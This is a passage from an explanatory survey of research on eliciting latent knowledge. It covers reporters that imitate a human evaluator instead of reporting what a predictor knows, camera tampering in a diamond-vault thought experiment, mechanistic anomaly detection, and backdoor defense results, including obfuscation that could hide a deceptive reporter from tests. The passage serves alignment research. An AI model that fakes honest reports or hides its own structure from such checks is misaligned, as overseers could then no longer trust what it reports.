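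The argument for heeding the dissenter also fails if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or for differing from one another. A reporter could then answer "stolen" at random in cases nobody can check, and its alarm would not be evidence about the diamond. The argument requires that the reporters differ because they come from different serious attempts to find the truth.

Canavan and colleagues' combined predictors helped only sometimes. The researchers didn't test a rule that rejects a plan after a single alarm, so their results don't settle how well this works.

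### Giving the shortcuts to a person

Some penalties may force even a bad reporter to contain a translator, alongside shortcuts like the one in the example of the robber who disables the camera early. If developers knew all such shortcuts in advance, they could build them in and train only the rest of the reporter. The best addition to the shortcuts would be the translator, and developers could then remove the shortcuts. But which shortcuts are useful depends on the predictor, the human model and the data, so nobody can list them beforehand.

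Christiano and colleagues suggest using imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge people can use to make better predictions. Here it would search for knowledge that helps a person, assisted by AI, get the lowest possible loss on the reporter's training objective, including penalties. The search should find both the translator and the shortcuts. Developers would then ask the same person to stop trying to minimize the loss and use that knowledge to give the best answers they can. In an ordinary trained reporter, the translator and the shortcuts may be mixed together in the same parameters, so developers have no comparable way to use one without the other.

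This works only if translation is part of the best strategy. Christiano and colleagues thought they could plausibly improve the penalties enough to ensure this, but put the chance below 50 per cent. The search must also be at least as good as gradient descent at finding ways to lower the loss. A person's background knowledge should help, but expressing a trick in a form people can use may take more computation than building it directly into a network.

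### Filling in part of the reporter

Another combination is meant for translators that are too long to be selected under a simplicity penalty. Training would produce only part of the reporter, and a second search would fill in the rest so that the complete reporter gave consistent answers. If the predictor works with quarks, the first part might specify that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The search would then look for a configuration in the predictor's model that fits this description.

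The penalty counts only the first part. In an invented example, the full translator is 5,000 units long, the human simulator is 1,000 and the short specification is 300. An ordinary simplicity penalty selects the simulator, while the new one selects the specification. The specification can be shorter than the simulator because a few facts may be enough to single out diamonds. Developers can then check the match by using the other things people know about diamonds as predictions.

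This might help where the penalty on fitting many predictors fails. That penalty can't offset the length of a long translator when the predictor is short. But if a short predictor and a few facts together determine the translator, it should have a short specification.

However, the search accepts any function that meets the specification. A function that returns "diamond" whenever an observer would believe a diamond is present may also pick out things that seem rare, hard and sparkly. The specification has to exclude this function, and nobody knows how to write a rule that does. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rule could be learned through training instead of written by hand, but they add that it isn't clear a suitable rule exists.

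### Why is the reporter consistent?

People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The direct translator's answers follow this pattern because something in the predictor links the two facts. The human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for an explanation of the footage in which objects stay where they are, and it can usually find one. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were most excited about using this difference to tell the two reporters apart, though they called the idea vague and had no definition of what counts as a reason for such a pattern.

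On this view, a reason is a way to verify that a pattern probably holds. The crudest way is to run the predictor and reporter on many inputs and count how often the pattern holds. A much shorter explanation might be that one neuron represents "diamond in the room at minute 10", another represents the same for minute 11, and a large weight connects them.

Developers could then use training to search for both a reporter and a reason for its consistency, with a preference for short reasons. The simulator's reason should be longer, because it has to explain how the predictor produces the correlations in the footage and then how human inference turns these into consistent answers. Developers might also prefer reasons that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter, but nobody has defined that distinction.

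Christiano and colleagues' third suggestion uses probability. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the human are modelling the same reality and that the reporter matches the corresponding parts correctly. For a reason r:

odds of H after finding r = odds of H before × P(r | H) / P(r | random reporter)

Suppose the odds of H start at one to a million, because nearly all possible matchings are wrong. If r is 100 million times as likely under H as it is for a random reporter, the odds rise to 100 to 1. But if r shows that the reporter gets consistent answers by searching for consistent stories, consistency is unsurprising under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change.

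A reporter with a more sophisticated way of faking consistency might fail the same test, because the explanation for its consistency would often depend on what the reporter computes about the training process. This could make the test harder to cheat than a check on the answers alone.

### From reasons to unusual causes

To use reasons in training, developers need a formal account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, looked for a kind of explanation weaker than proof. Their "heuristic estimator" takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess that further arguments can change. If no argument connects two quantities X and Y, the default is to treat them as independent:

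E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

Suppose a camera shows the diamond in 90 per cent of forecasts and a weight sensor gives a normal reading in 90 per cent. The default guess is that both happen in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If both actually happen in 89 per cent, something must explain the other 8 points, such as an activation that represents the diamond and affects both forecasts. The paper set out properties that an estimator should have, but no existing candidate satisfied them. It left open whether any estimator could accept valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

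Christiano applied the idea to the vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Developers would collect forecasts in which they were confident the diamond was safe, and find an explanation for why the diamond appears on camera in those forecasts. When it appears in a new forecast, they would check whether the same explanation applies. If a thief is feeding the camera a false picture, the diamond appears for a different reason, and developers can reject the plan without knowing that reason or having a translation of "diamond".

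The check depends on the trusted forecasts being free of undetected tampering. If they aren't, the explanation might cover tampering too. The check could also reject a harmless plan that protects the diamond in a new way, so developers need to decide how different two causes must be to count as different reasons.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified form of the problem in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen secret input, and a defender tries to recognise that input when it arrives. They proved that an efficient defence exists for every efficiently learnable class of functions, but that none covers all polynomial-size circuits. TheVERY proof of the second result uses indistinguishability obfuscation, the same scrambling technique that would hide a human simulator from tests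 of its structure. The second result concerns circuits that an attacker has designed, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such circuits.

### Comparisons where the answer is known

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler anomaly detectors on language models trained to make systematic mistakes, like those that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They compared many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none was effective across all the models and tasks.

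Combining criteria in a single probe has helped modestly on such models. In Mallen and colleagues' hardest test, adding a comparison of the two possible answers to each question helped probes trained with labels on an early enough layer recover 3 to 7 percentage points more of the gap between the reference probes. Probes combining three criteria still left at least a quarter of the gap unrecovered, even though the training labels already ruled out imitating Bob.

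Success on one dataset may not carry over to another. On Roger and colleagues' tampering benchmark, the technique that scored best on the diamond programs did no better than the simple baselines on function correctness.

### Training a sequence of reporters

Several prize-winning entries in the 2022 contest applied a simplicity penalty many times instead of once. Developers would train a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each slightly more complex than the last, with reporters R₁, R₂, …, R_N. The penalty would measure how much each reporter differs from the one before it:

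penalty for R_k = complexity of the change from R_{k−1} to R_k

For a simple enough predictor, the direct translator may be the simplest reporter, so R₁ should translate. Suppose each later predictor requires a 50-unit update to the translator, while switching to a human simulator requires 400 units. Training then keeps the translator at every step. After 20 steps the updates total 1,000 units, more than the 400 needed to switch, but the penalty applies to each step separately. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because small updates are enough to keep it honest.

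The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, a predictor that reasons about whole objects might begin to simulate individual cells as well and average the two forecasts. It could give the cells a weight of 1 per cent at first, then 2 per cent, and so on. The forecasts change smoothly, but the translator needs a new set of definitions to cover the cells. If these definitions take 5,000 units and a simulator of a person takes 400, training adds the simulator. The finished reporter translates facts that the predictor stores in the old form and imitates a person when reporting facts stored in the new one.

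The predictor might learn to convert objects into cells for its own use, for example to examine an important region in more detail, and the reporter could reuse that conversion. But the counterexample assumes that translation is more complex than either prediction method. The Center therefore finds it easy to imagine that the predictor would improve its forecasts more by putting the same capacity into the new method, until that method replaced the old one.

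Other entrants proposed a sequence of evaluators, each with more time or scientific knowledge than the last, and hoped that a reporter trained on their labels would extrapolate to the truth. If ten evaluators provide labels, the reporter might instead learn to imitate a twelfth, slightly better one, who still misses some tampering. Developers could mark each label with the evaluator's number, so that imitating one evaluator wouldn't fit the others' mistakes. The reporter might then learn the process that produced the labels, which doesn't determine what evaluator number 1,000 would say.

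### Would a safe method extrapolate too far?

Two arguments cast doubt on all of these combinations, whichever criteria developers choose. The first starts by assuming that a successful method exists. Given labels for a set of easy cases, the method produces a reporter that never answers "yes, the diamond is there" when it isn't, and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

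Developers could add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and reporter, and accept a "yes" from either reporter. Neither reporter gives a false "yes", so accepting either one's "yes" doesn't introduce errors. If developers can always find a predictor whose activations support a further case, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

By then the method would have settled cases where people have to decide how to extend their own concepts. A diamond rebuilt as its mirror image is still a diamond for any purpose its owner is likely to have, but a dog rebuilt the same way might look healthy and then starve because its body couldn't digest ordinary food. To treat these cases differently, the method would need to know what people value about diamonds and dogs, yet it learned only from factual answers about easy cases. Proponents of this argument consider that implausible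 but acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

One reply is that a process can make progress forever and still cover very little. Suppose a classifier works on short documents and each round learns to ignore one more space at the end. It can handle longer documents every round without learning anything about other long documents. A guarantee of one new case per round therefore doesn't imply that the process reaches the difficult cases.

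Another reply is that most of the argument's surprising result is already contained in its assumptions. If "every case" includes cases where the meaning of "diamond" is unclear, there was never much reason to believe that a suitable predictor would always exist. If those cases are excluded, the method never has to extend the concept.

Requiring zero false answers is also unrealistic. If each round has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an error, the chance of completing 1,000 rounds without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent. Developers could require agreement among reporters that use different sensors, but this removes only the errors the reporters don't share.

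Christiano and colleagues ask for less than the argument assumes, because they set ambiguous cases aside. If an AI assembled a strawberry atom by atom, the reporter wouldn't have to decide whether the result counted as a strawberry, but saying that it grew on a plant would be wrong. A search could likewise avoid plans whose outcomes are unclear and choose ones that clearly leave the diamond in the vault.

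However, recognising an unclear case may require knowledge of what people value. Someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not see the dog as an unclear case. The argument is therefore stronger for open-ended categories such as "healthy" than for whether a camera is showing the room.

### Could an interpretation be made to fit?

The second argument applies even if developers could guarantee that the reporter translates. A translation assigns words to parts of the predictor's state, and each assignment makes some sentences true and others false. Training tests only whether an assignment makes the teacher's answers true, and many assignments can do that.

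Some features would pass by accident. If a predictor had a billion independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be on or off, about 10⁹ / 2²⁰ ≈ 950 of them would match any given set of 20 labels by chance. With 40 labels, the expected number falls to about 0.001, so more data quickly eliminates chance matches.

More data doesn't rule out an interpretation constructed to match the teacher's answers. A reporter could work out what the teacher would say, then interpret the predictor's state in a way that makes that answer true. This would technically be a translation, but it would repeat all the teacher's mistakes. Similarly, there is a proof that a flexible enough mapping can align almost any network with any algorithm for its task. This argument concerns what counts as a translation, unlike the 2026 impossibility theorem, which concerns feedback on behaviour.

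Developers could require one fixed dictionary for all questions and penalise its complexity, which makes it harder to invent a separate interpretation for each answer. They could also check that changing the part called "diamond" has the consequences people expect. But different things can have the same causal structure. A simple model of planets orbiting a star looks much like an early model of electrons orbiting a nucleus, and without labels it may be impossible to tell them apart.

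The network's training history might provide the missing label. If a feature appears just after pictures of cats enter the training data, that is evidence that it refers to cats. Tracking features through training is similar to training a sequence of reporters, and both methods could fail if the network reorganises abruptly.

Another proposal is to train the reporter on experts' interpretations of particular parts of the network, so that its answers have to depend on how those parts work. The reporter would still reproduce the experts' systematic errors, and the experts would first have to interpret enough of the network to provide the training data.

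Christiano and colleagues' idea of examining why a reporter's answers agree with the teacher's addresses this argument most directly. If the reporter builds an interpretation to suit the teacher, that step produces the agreement, and a full explanation would include it.
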